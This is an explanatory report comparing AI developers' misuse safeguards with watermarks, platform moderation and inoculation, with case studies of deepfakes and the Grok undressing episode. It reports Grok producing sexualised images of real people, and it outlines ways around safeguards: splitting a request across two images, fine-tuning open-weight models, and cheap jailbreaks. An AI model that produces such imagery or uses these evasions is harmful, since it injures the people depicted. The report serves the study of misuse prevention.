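# How well AI developers' safeguards prevent misuse, compared with watermarks, platform moderation and public inoculation

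## How AI misuse turns into harm and how prevention is measured

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. One familiar form is the deepfake, an image, video or audio recording made or altered with AI to falsely depict a real person or event. People use deepfakes to put acquaintances and celebrities into pornography, to impersonate relatives in scams, and to make politicians appear to say things they never said. Pornographic deepfakes are a type of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which is any sexual or sexualised image of a real person made or shared without that person's consent.

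Fake intimate imagery seems to be far more common than political fakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites figures showing that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic, and in a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made such images of them. These numbers are rough, since most evidence on the subject comes from incident databases and journalism and very little from population-level studies. Political fakes can be well funded. According to eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026), a highly realistic fake video of a US Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" was part of a multimillion-dollar run of AI-generated advertising before the 2026 midterm elections.

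Attempts to prevent this harm act either before or after the content is created. A developer-side safeguard is a measure that the maker of an AI system builds in or operates, such as refusing a request or banning an account. A downstream countermeasure is one that platforms, authorities, institutions or the public operate once the content exists.

### From tool to harm

A deepfake causes harm after several steps. Someone gets hold of a capable tool, generates the content and distributes it, and other people view it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) divides the early steps further for intimate imagery. The maker needs, in turn, a tool, a source photo, a private place to generate the image and a separate channel to post it. Each step takes some effort, and a safeguard can act at each one.

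In June 2024 Jessica Guistolise learned that a man she knew in Minneapolis had turned photos from her Facebook page into pornography. CNBC's *How a ‘nudify’ site turned a group of friends into key figures* (2025) describes the case. The man had done the same to more than 80 women using DeepSwap, a website that requires no technical skill and charges $19.99 a month for its premium version. Its terms of service forbid users to upload a third party's personal information without consent, but the site accepted the photos. As far as the women know, he never distributed the pornography. His wife found it on his computer and photographed the screen.

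The harm occurred even though the chain stopped before distribution. Guistolise told a legislative committee that she had been afraid to leave her house for weeks, and she had to notify her employer's human resources staff that the images existed, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos*. Another of the women, Molly Kelley, was six months pregnant when she found out, and her doctor warned her that stress was affecting her body's insulin production. The women and the wife already knew the pictures were fake, so even a flawless deepfake detector would have given them no new information. They were frightened partly because the images might still get out. The law offered little help, because the federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers publishing such images but not creating them.

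The election fake appeared on Facebook during Ireland's presidential campaign in October 2025. The video, styled as a news bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ, announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. It used AI-generated versions of a real newsreader, a real political correspondent and Connolly herself, according to the Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'*. An account named "RTÉ News AI" posted it. The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and users shared it nearly 200 times, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025). Osborne's *Deepfake AI video 'disgraceful attempt to mislead voters', Connolly says* reports almost 30,000 views before Facebook took it down.

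Accounts differ on what prompted the removal. The Electoral Commission told RTÉ that it had flagged the videos through channels agreed with the platforms in advance, while The Irish Times attributes the removal to a query from another newspaper. X left the posts up with a "manipulated media" label. RTÉ's *Meta removes AI videos spreading Áras election misinformation* reports that some commenters thought the bulletin looked realistic and others dismissed it as a fake.

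That split among viewers matters much more here than it would have in Minnesota, because an intimate deepfake harms its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake. A Connolly supporter who believed the bulletin might have stayed at home on polling day, while one who recognised it as fake lost only a little time. An election fake works mainly by being believed, so a label or a quick correction can undo much of its effect. Some harm doesn't depend on belief, however. The campaign had to spend time on denials, and Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, describe a "liar's dividend", by which public figures use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss authentic recordings.

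Generating an image and publishing it can also be a single step. On X, users can ask the built-in chatbot Grok in a public thread to alter somebody's photo, which is often already on the platform, and the result appears as a public post.

### What a developer's safety team does

How much a developer can do to prevent misuse depends on how people access the model. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, which lets the developer screen and log what they do. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model.

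For a closed model, prevention begins with a usage policy, which sets out what users may and may not do. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's team writes this policy for its Claude models and then has outside specialists, in fields such as terrorism or child safety, test it with difficult prompts. In one such test during the 2024 US election, Anthropic worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to examine when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner directing users to an authoritative source.

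Other safeguards go into the model itself. Developers filter the training data so that the model has less harmful material to learn from. The video company Runway does this with automated classifiers and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known files. It aims to keep out sexual content involving adults as well as minors, according to Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety*. Later, in refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it usually declines them. Before release, staff or hired outsiders try to get forbidden output from the model, which is called red-teaming. Testing sometimes changes the product. Anthropic's evaluators concluded that a planned tool for letting Claude operate a computer could help spammers, so the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts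 before launching it.

Once the product is running, much of the prevention relies on classifiers, which are models that sort content into permitted and forbidden. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes this process for an image generator. A language model first checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A second model then checks the text together with any uploaded pictures, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Checking text and pictures together is important because a harmful request can be split between them. Fontana and colleagues found Grok users who uploaded one image of a person and another of a costume and asked for a swap, which may look innocent from the wording alone.

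Anthropic's last task is to watch for patterns over time. It summarizes individual interactions and reviews the summaries by account, which can expose an automated influence operation whose messages look harmless individually. It also follows hacker forums and social media for new methods of abuse. It issues warnings and terminates accounts based on what it finds.

Most of the safeguards on this list are unavailable for open-weight models. The developer can still filter the data, train refusals and red-team before release, but cannot screen requests or ban anyone once people run the model on their own machines. Protection added through training is also easy to undo. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed techniques meant to make models resist harmful modification.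 It also reports that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

### Measures that act on finished content

Some downstream measures depend on information that the developer adds when the content is made. Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. Content Credentials are a signed version of that record under an industry standard called C2PA. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself that a matching detector can find. OpenAI adds both Content Credentials and a watermark to the output of its image generator.

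Platforms can remove content after a complaint or block further copies by hash matching. They can also leave it up with a label, as X did with the Connolly video, and rely on viewers to take notice. Prebunking, also called psychological inoculation, warns people about manipulation techniques before they encounter a particular fake, so that they recognise the techniques later.

In the Irish case, platforms could remove or label the video, although thousands of people had already watched it by then. In the Minnesota case they could do neither because, as far as anyone knows, the images never reached a platform. The remaining places to intervene were the DeepSwap website, the payment for it, and the law on making such images at all.

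### Test results, coverage and harm prevented

Claims about how well a safeguard works usually rest on one of three measurements, which people often confuse. The first is success in a test. For example, OpenAI tested its image system with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures and counted how many such pictures would have reached the user. For the main version of Images 2.5, the share was 0.52% in the sexual category and 0.35% in the political one.

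These are good results on small samples. The published percentages are consistent with one failure in about 190 sexual prompts. If the true failure rate were 2%, a test of that size would still have one failure or none about a tenth of the time. OpenAI also notes that the test set is fixed and that its numbers do not represent how often such prompts arise in ordinary use.

Even a low failure rate per request can let through many harmful images when there are many requests. OpenAI says its image models produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to The Next Web. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is an attempt at a sexual deepfake and that the 0.52% failure rate found in testing holds. About 1,560 forbidden images would then get through each week. Repeated attempts also raise a single user's chance of success. A user who could make 100 independent attempts, each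 with a 0.52% chance of success, would have roughly a 41% chance of succeeding at least once. This is one reason developers ban accounts as well as refusing requests.

The second measurement is coverage, the share of misuse attempts or harmful items that a safeguard applies to at all. The man in Minneapolis did not need to get past OpenAI's filters, because he went to a site that sells what those filters block. According to CNBC, a July 2025 analysis of 85 such "nudify" services put their combined audience at 18.6 million unique visitors a month. A mainstream developer's refusals cover none of that traffic, however well they score in tests. RTÉ traced the Connolly video to a Facebook account but not to a generator, so it is unclear whether a developer's safeguard failed or was never involved.

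The public presumably cares about the third measurement, the net reduction in harm. It differs from the other two because of displacement, the movement of blocked users to another tool, site or method. MrDeepFakes, by 2023 the leading deepfake pornography site with 43,000 videos, shut down in May 2025. Experts told CNBC that the chat service Discord then became an increasingly popular meeting place. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums where people make intimate deepfakes, which found that new US regulation did not suppress activity. Neither observation shows how many people moved and how many gave up.

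A simple formula puts these quantities together:

share of harm prevented = c × b × (1 − d)

The share of harm a safeguard prevents is c × b × (1 − d), where c is coverage (the share of misuse attempts the safeguard applies to), b is the block rate (the share of those attempts it stops), and d is displacement (the share of blocked attempts that succeed elsewhere). In a hypothetical case where c = 0.6, b = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the safeguard prevents 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.27, or 27% of the harm. Raising the block rate to 0.99 would increase this to only about 30%, while halving displacement to 0.25 would increase it to about 41%.

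The formula treats every attempt as equally harmful and every substitute as equally good, and both assumptions can be wrong. Someone who loses two days finding another video generator may miss the election, but the same delay does little to protect the subject of an intimate deepfake. Determined users also account for a large share of the total. In the Grok data, 170 repeat requesters, a fifth of those who obtained sexualised images, accounted for 56% of the cases. They are probably the people most willing to look for another tool.

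The first safeguard leaves 0.73 of the original harm. If a downstream layer, such as platform moderation, stops 40% of that, it prevents another 0.4 × 0.73 ≈ 0.29, and the two layers together prevent about 0.56 of the original harm. Bengio and colleagues call this stacking of imperfect layers defence-in-depth and compare it to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

The 0.56 is correct only if the second layer works equally well on everything the first layer missed, and often it does not. In this example, the remaining 0.73 consists of 0.40 from attempts that never met the developer's safeguard, 0.27 from users who went elsewhere after a refusal, and 0.06 from requests that slipped through. Suppose the platform recognises fakes by a watermark that only this developer embeds. It can then act only on the 0.06, and catching all of it would raise the total from 0.27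 to only 0.33.

The calculation also fails for private use, because moderation cannot reach images that stay on a hard drive. Attackers adapt as well. Bengio and colleagues point to research in which attacks designed to break each layer in turn got through several at once. Someone who installs an open-weight model to avoid refusals may well also know how to leave out the watermark.

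## The dispute over stopping misuse at the model or after it

Researchers disagree about whether developers or downstream institutions should do most to prevent misuse. Nearly all would keep both kinds of measure, but they differ over which kind can work at scale and how much legitimate use society should give up to prevent misuse.

### The missing context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known case for downstream defences. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that an output is usually harmful only in a particular context, which the model lacks the information to recognise. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or file. The message might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and ask them to open an attachment. A real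 colleague could send the same words. Only the attachment is malicious, and the attacker has no reason to show it to the model. A developer could rule out phishing emails only by stopping the model from writing emails at all.

Propaganda raises the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. Even a model that refused to write anything false could therefore help a propagandist, who could ask it for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards.

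In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of preventing misuse by giving the model more information about its user, because a model with access to people's personal data would itself become a security risk. They also point out that restrictions hurt defenders, who need capable models to find and fix flaws in their own software, while a motivated attacker can train a separate tool. They would rather put the main defences where the attacker uses the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and browser warnings, which work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

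Intimate deepfakes fit this argument less well. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed them as an exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person in a photo has consented. The only dependable safeguard is to refuse all nude images, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off and many developers already do. They concede a good deal in this footnote, because it means that missing context prevents a developer from stopping misuse only when the innocent requests that look the same are too valuable to refuse. Few people lose much when an image generator won't produce nudes. The trade-off is worse for requests to put someone in a swimsuit or a costume, and worse still for realistic pictures of politicians, which satirists and campaigns also want.

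### Bottlenecks and friction

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong at the model and others don't, and that blanket rules either way are unhelpful. The case for acting at the developer is largely that fewer organisations have to act. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so few companies can make one. When one of them changes a filter, the change reaches every user of its service. A downstream defence may need action from thousands of schools, hospitals, platforms and police forces. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this difficulty in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they blame weak government for the slow progress on downstream measures in the United States.

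Another argument for safeguards in the model is that even those a determined expert can defeat may still stop someone who is acting on impulse or has little skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and that removing a model from hosting sites deters many casual offenders. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that refusals make misuse harder for casual attackers. They also see an advantage in closed models because whole accounts can be reviewed, as Anthropic does, and investigators sometimes have the finished propaganda campaign as evidence too. The prospect of a ban or prosecution may also deter some people.

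Both arguments weaken as the number of AI suppliers grows. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) report in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, they add, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Suppliers also differ in how well they protect their models. When outside testers tried the safeguards of four frontier models under identical conditions in July 2026, those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. These results count against the view that safeguards in closed products are always brittle, but they also show that a strong safeguard at one company achieves little if an attacker can go to another.

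Friction works only when the next option is noticeably harder, and for the man in Minneapolis it was not.

### Weighing blocked misuse against blocked use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) offers a way to decide when restricting a capability is justified. It divides misuse into stages, in which someone acquires the capability, the misuse causes harm, and others respond. Early measures tend to be blunt, because the developer knows less about what a user will do than a platform or court learns later. Nearly every restriction therefore also blocks some legitimate use, which the paper calls the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

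They express the trade-off as one ratio multiplied by another. In simplified form, where a blocked request loses all of its value or harm, it is:

harm prevented ÷ benefit lost = (M × h ÷ U × v) × (t ÷ f), with U × v taken together as the divisor

M is the number of misuses, h is the average harm of each, U is the number of legitimate uses, and v is their average value. The filter blocks a share t of the misuses and, by mistake, a share f of the legitimate uses. A result above 1 means that the harm the filter prevents is greater than the benefit lost from the legitimate uses it blocks.

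If an image service receives one abusive request for every 1,000 legitimate ones, and each abusive image does 200 times as much harm as an ordinary image does good, the first bracket is 0.2. A filter that blocks 90% of the abuse and 1% of the legitimate requests has a second bracket of 90, so the result is 18. With the same first bracket, an email filter that caught half of all phishing but also blocked 40% of ordinary messages would have a result of 0.25, meaning it would do four times as much harm as it prevented. Displacement lowers these results. If half of the blocked abusers succeed elsewhere, the image filter's result falls from 18 to 9.

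Anderljung and Hazell conclude that restrictions are justified when later measures do too little, the potential harm is large and a targeted method exists. Restricting an app such as DeepNude, which was built to remove the clothes from photos of people, is easy to justify because the app has almost no legitimate use. Restrictions on general image generators seemed much harder to justify in 2023. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 rejected a request for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat, and the paper predicted that such filters would mostly catch innocent requests. Filters have improved a great deal since then, but published figures often cover only one side of the trade-off between blocking misuse and allowing legitimate use. The 0.52% failure rate for ChatGPT Images 2.5, for example, covers forbidden pictures that got through but not acceptable ones that the system blocked.

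The paper also recommends developer measures that don't block or change the user's request but make later steps against misuse easier, such as hidden watermarks and logs that investigators can obtain with a warrant. These have very little effect on legitimate users, apart from some loss of privacy. They also make the two camps harder to separate, since a platform that relies on a watermark depends on the developer to add it.

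### What an open release adds

Open-weight models make the dispute more pressing because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes judging them by their marginal risk, the risk they add beyond that already posed by closed models or older technology.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the test's six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, works out how much of that risk exists without open models, and identifies the defences that already deal with it. The assessor then provides evidence of the risk the release would add, analyses how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. Showing that an open model can write a phishing email would satisfy very little of this test, since people can write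 such emails themselves and scanners already look for them.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies and found too little research to establish the marginal risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on the framework, report that automated searches for software flaws pose a low marginal risk and that intimate imagery poses a substantial one. Existing defences probably explain much of that difference. Software companies can run the same searches and fix the flaws they find, but a person depicted in a fake nude has no comparable remedy.

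The test has a weakness when releases come in quick succession. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can compound even if each looks acceptable alone. If every release raised the risk by 5% over the one before, ten releases would raise it by about 63%. An assessor who compared each model only with the previous one would never see a large increase. Comparing each model's risk with the level at a fixed date would avoid this, though someone would have to choose the date.

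### Adapting before a capability spreads

If AI capabilities are going to spread anyway, society can prepare for them. Bernardi and colleagues call this adaptation and compare it to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build for a warmer world. They group the measures by the stage at which each one acts. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or riskier, defence keeps the use from causing its initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

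The fake bulletin about Catherine Connolly shows how this would work. Stricter identity checks might have kept someone from opening an account called "RTÉ News AI", and criminal penalties might have deterred them. Labels and public awareness could have kept viewers from believing the video. If it had misled enough voters to cast doubt on the result, the authorities could have investigated or, in an extreme case, held the vote again, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done. Bernardi and colleagues present such measures as examples and do not claim that any particular one works.

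In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious actors by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner objects that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop within a couple of years, so keeping it out of reach would require ever more intrusive surveillance.

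Toner proposes using the delay between when a leading developer first shows a capability and when anyone can have it. During this period, which she calls an adaptation buffer, governments and companies know what is coming and can prepare for it. She supports keeping new models closed for a time because this lengthens the buffer, and she wants better forecasts so that preparation starts earlier. Developer safeguards contribute to this plan by giving governments and companies more time to prepare.

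It is uncertain how long safeguards can delay misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. Public institutions rarely move that fast, and Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Toner herself warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly. For intimate deepfakes, the buffer has already run out, because the tools are on open websites and many use models that are free to download.

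### Layers with thin evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats technical safeguards and societal resilience as layers of the same defence, and does not side with either camp. It defines resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm. Its examples for synthetic media include media literacy, real-time detection, systems for issuing corrections, and legal liability for people who spread undisclosed fakes.

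This is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it doesn't tell a government which measures to fund next. The report describes current resilience efforts as uneven and "largely untested", with little concrete evidence that most of them work against AI-related harms. The evidence on developers also has gaps, because companies vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring. Most of the programmes the report lists have little funding. Microsoft and OpenAI's Societal Resilience Fund has $2 million, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion to several causes, of which AI resilience is only one.

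The report finds that developers' formal safety frameworks focus on a few severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and give less emphasis to intimate imagery.

### Intimate deepfakes and biological weapons compared

Whether developers or downstream institutions can do more depends partly on how scarce the capability is. Tools for making intimate deepfakes are cheap and widely available. The most capable general-purpose models still come from a small group of companies, so those companies' safeguards cover a larger share of the places where a novice might seek help with biological weapons. That coverage is incomplete, however. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards.

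Researchers disagree about how much the models add. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the relevant information was already online and that the hard part was the laboratory work. Early trials supported them, finding that AI gave little or no benefit over an internet search. But in a later test OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. A more recent trial found that models without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks. Obtaining materials and carrying out the work remain serious obstacles, but models now offer more than a search engine does.

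In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all released models with extra protection because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The protection includes classifiers, which the report rates as very effective at reducing misuse, although some attacks still defeat them. The report's second key update, by Bengio and colleagues, also found that removing dangerous material from training data works better against complex abilities, such as weapons development, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

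The number of attempts that a safeguard must stop matters just as much. Intimate deepfakes harm one person at a time, so a measure that prevents half of them, after accounting for offenders who switch to other tools, spares roughly half of the victims. A single successful biological attack could kill thousands. If 20 people capable of such an attack sought help from a model, and its safeguards had a 95% chance of stopping each of them, the chance that at least one got through would be about 64%. If companies that make synthetic DNA also screened their orders and caught 90% of the remainder, that chance would fall to about 10%, provided the two checks failed independently. Neither figure is an estimate of the real risk, but they show that an excellent safeguard may be inadequate by itself against a rare catastrophe and that a second barrier can greatly reduce the risk.

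That second barrier is downstream of the model, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. An attacker needs physical materials, and suppliers can check who is buying them whether or not AI was involved. Someone making an intimate deepfake, however, needs only a photo, which is often on a public profile, so the tool that makes the image is usually the last place to stop it from being made.

Society can also repair some harms better than others. A correction can undo much of a political fake's effect, but deleting an intimate image cannot undo the distress it has already caused. Vaccines and stockpiled equipment can limit an outbreak but cannot reverse deaths. Downstream measures can therefore do the most against political fakes, at least when the correction reaches voters in time. They can do much less about intimate deepfakes, so the case for blocking those early is strong even though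 many tools escape the block.

The effect of refusals on legitimate use supports the opposite conclusion. A developer can refuse to generate nudes with little loss, while a broad refusal to discuss dangerous biology would obstruct medical research. Anderljung and Hazell suggest approving legitimate researchers individually, which would preserve much of the benefit but only works if the developer controls access to the model.

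### Evidence that would change the answer

The strongest evidence for developer safeguards would be a fall in total harm after a restriction. A drop in forbidden output from one product is weaker evidence, because users may have moved to other tools. Researchers would need to follow the same users across tools, or survey potential victims before and after the change. X's limits on Grok allow part of this comparison, but only on one platform. If the number of victims stayed level while a large service tightened its rules, that would cast serious doubt on the bottleneck argument for that harm.

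The downstream position needs trials showing that corrections, removals or screening reduce harm among the people exposed, with drawbacks that society will accept. Cases in which the harm is done before any platform or authority can act, as in Minneapolis, count against it. Proof that developers can block most misuse with little burden on other users would also count against it, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can do this.

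For biological risks, larger trials could compare novices who use a model with novices who have only the internet. Legal and safety concerns limit such trials, so researchers substitute harmless tasks and have to guess how well the results apply to dangerous ones. Toner's proposal is easier to check, because researchers could record how long each worrying capability takes to reach open-weight models and how long it takes to put the matching defence in place.

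Developers already hold some of the most useful data. Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that outsiders had no reliable evidence of how well companies detect misuse on their own services, and asked for regular transparency reports. Counts of banned accounts would help only a little unless outsiders also knew how much misuse the companies missed, how many legitimate users they blocked, and how often banned users came back.

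## Sexualised images from Grok on X before and after limits were added

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, X gave its users a new way to edit photos of real people with Grok, and within days many were using it to undress women and children in pictures. xAI tightened the tool's limits twice in the first half of January. Because the same product ran with weak limits and then stronger ones, the episode comes closer than most to a before-and-after test of a developer's safeguards, but the test was unplanned and the available measurements are hard to compare.

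### Safety staff at xAI

For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three members, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post article by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The article drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. The safety team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so sexual images may never have been its main concern. A small group of senior leaders held the other key safety roles, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

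*Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report by Gold, names the three as Vincent Stark, the head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led work on safety in post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on the model's personality and behaviour. Neither report establishes why they left. Around the same time, according to one of Gold's sources, Musk held a meeting where he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine, the company's image and video generator.

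The employees who raised concerns had little power over the product. Safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, but struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. Gold's sources say that X's safety team had little or no oversight of what Grok posted. One person who worked on the image generator told the Post that requests to undress someone had been common since spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, but the company was largely failing to enforce the ban.

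Much of this rests on anonymous sources, and neither company answered the Post's detailed questions. Musk said publicly that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that occasional failures come from "adversarial hacking" of prompts, which the company fixes at once. His explanation doesn't fit what happened in January, when simple requests in public threads were enough to produce sexualised images.

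### From the launch to the block of 14 January

Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, a copy of a report in The Independent, dates the editing feature to 29 December. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, found that the trend may have started with adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Almost immediately, other users began making similar requests about women who had not consented. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

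In the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's account between 31 December and 8 January. That was about fourteen times the 311,762 images from the previous nine days.

The company at first held users responsible. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X suspended some accounts and removed some images, but more kept appearing.

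The first limit on the tool came on 8 January according to the Times, or 9 January according to Fortune (2026). After that, people who tagged Grok in a post could get an image only if they had a paid subscription. Fortune notes that paying users have credit card details on file, which in theory makes offenders easier to identify. But an "edit image" button on X still worked for everyone, and Grok's separate app and website still made images for free, according to The Portland Medium's *After ‘Digital Undressing’ Criticism, Elon Musk’s Grok Limits Some Image Generation*.

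On 14 January, xAI announced a second limit. It said it would stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, and this time the rule covered paying subscribers too, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also promised to block the generation of such images in places where the law forbids them. Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make such images in the Grok app after the announcement.

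### Four measurements

The Times took its total, which covers images of every kind, from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to pick out images containing women and the other to classify whether images were sexual. People then checked a selection by hand. The reporters estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million images, were sexual, and they call this estimate conservative.

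The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million Grok images. An AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share implies about 3 million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of 23,000.

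Sampling error hardly affects the 65% figure. It matters more for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. Chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any classification errors would add to the uncertainty. The Center's definition of sexualised images included swimwear and underwear, as well as sexual positions and fluids meant to look sexual, so its figure is not a count of illegal images. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

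AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, found that around half of 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, most of them women. By 13 and 14 January the share was below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Most of the first sample predates the surge, so revealing pictures already made up about half of Grok's output while the total was still fairly low. The surge therefore seems to have multiplied an existing use.

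Fontana and colleagues did a later, stricter study. X had refused their request for research data, so they used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times and collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had produced an image in 51,477 of these, and the images could still be retrieved in 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a human reviewer confirmed that in 1,526 of them, or 3.05% of those with retrievable images, a user had asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had made it. Excluding 57 cases in which the user claimed to be the person shown lowers the share to 2.94%. X may have removed some of the missing images for abuse, but even if all of them were abusive, the share would be 5.8%.

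| Source | Dates | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Images with sexualised depictions of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Images with sexualised depictions of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January, then 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal attire | About half, then below 10% |
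| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which Grok made a requested intimate image of a real person | About 3% |

### Why 65% minus 3% means nothing

The second and fourth rows count different things, so the drop between them, of 62 percentage points or 95%, doesn't measure how much the limits cut abuse. The Center judged images by how they looked, so its 65% would include a swimwear picture that an adult-content creator ordered of herself, or one of a woman who does not exist. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request, a real person and a result that complied with the request, and many of the Center's images would fail that test.

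Nobody knows how many of the early January images would fail to meet the stricter definition. A later share of 3% would be a fall of more than 90% if images meeting that definition made up 40% of Grok's output then, but a fall of 70% if they made up 10%. The units also differ, because a conversation that produced several abusive pictures counts only once.

The dates also make the two samples hard to compare. The later sample begins six weeks after the Center's ended. By then, only paying subscribers could get images by tagging Grok, and the trend had been fading for some time. People who had joined in because everyone else was doing it would presumably have stopped even without a filter. Fontana and colleagues have no sample from before the limits and say they cannot tell whether the abuse rose or fell. Applying their method to images from the first week of January would settle much of this,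 and xAI presumably has the records to do it.

### What the limits achieved

The two AI Forensics samples are the best evidence of a drop because both used the same measure. The share of revealing images fell by about four fifths in two weeks. The number of such images must have fallen further, because the Times found that the subscription rule greatly reduced Grok's total output. For example, if the total had fallen from 500,000 images a day to 100,000, revealing images would have fallen from about 250,000 a day to fewer than 10,000, or by at least 96%.

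The block announced on 14 January can explain little of that drop, since AI Forensics took its second sample on 13 and 14 January. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) reports CNN's observation that Grok's account had already changed how it responded in the preceding days. The subscription rule and these unannounced changes probably caused most of the early decline, with some contribution from waning interest.

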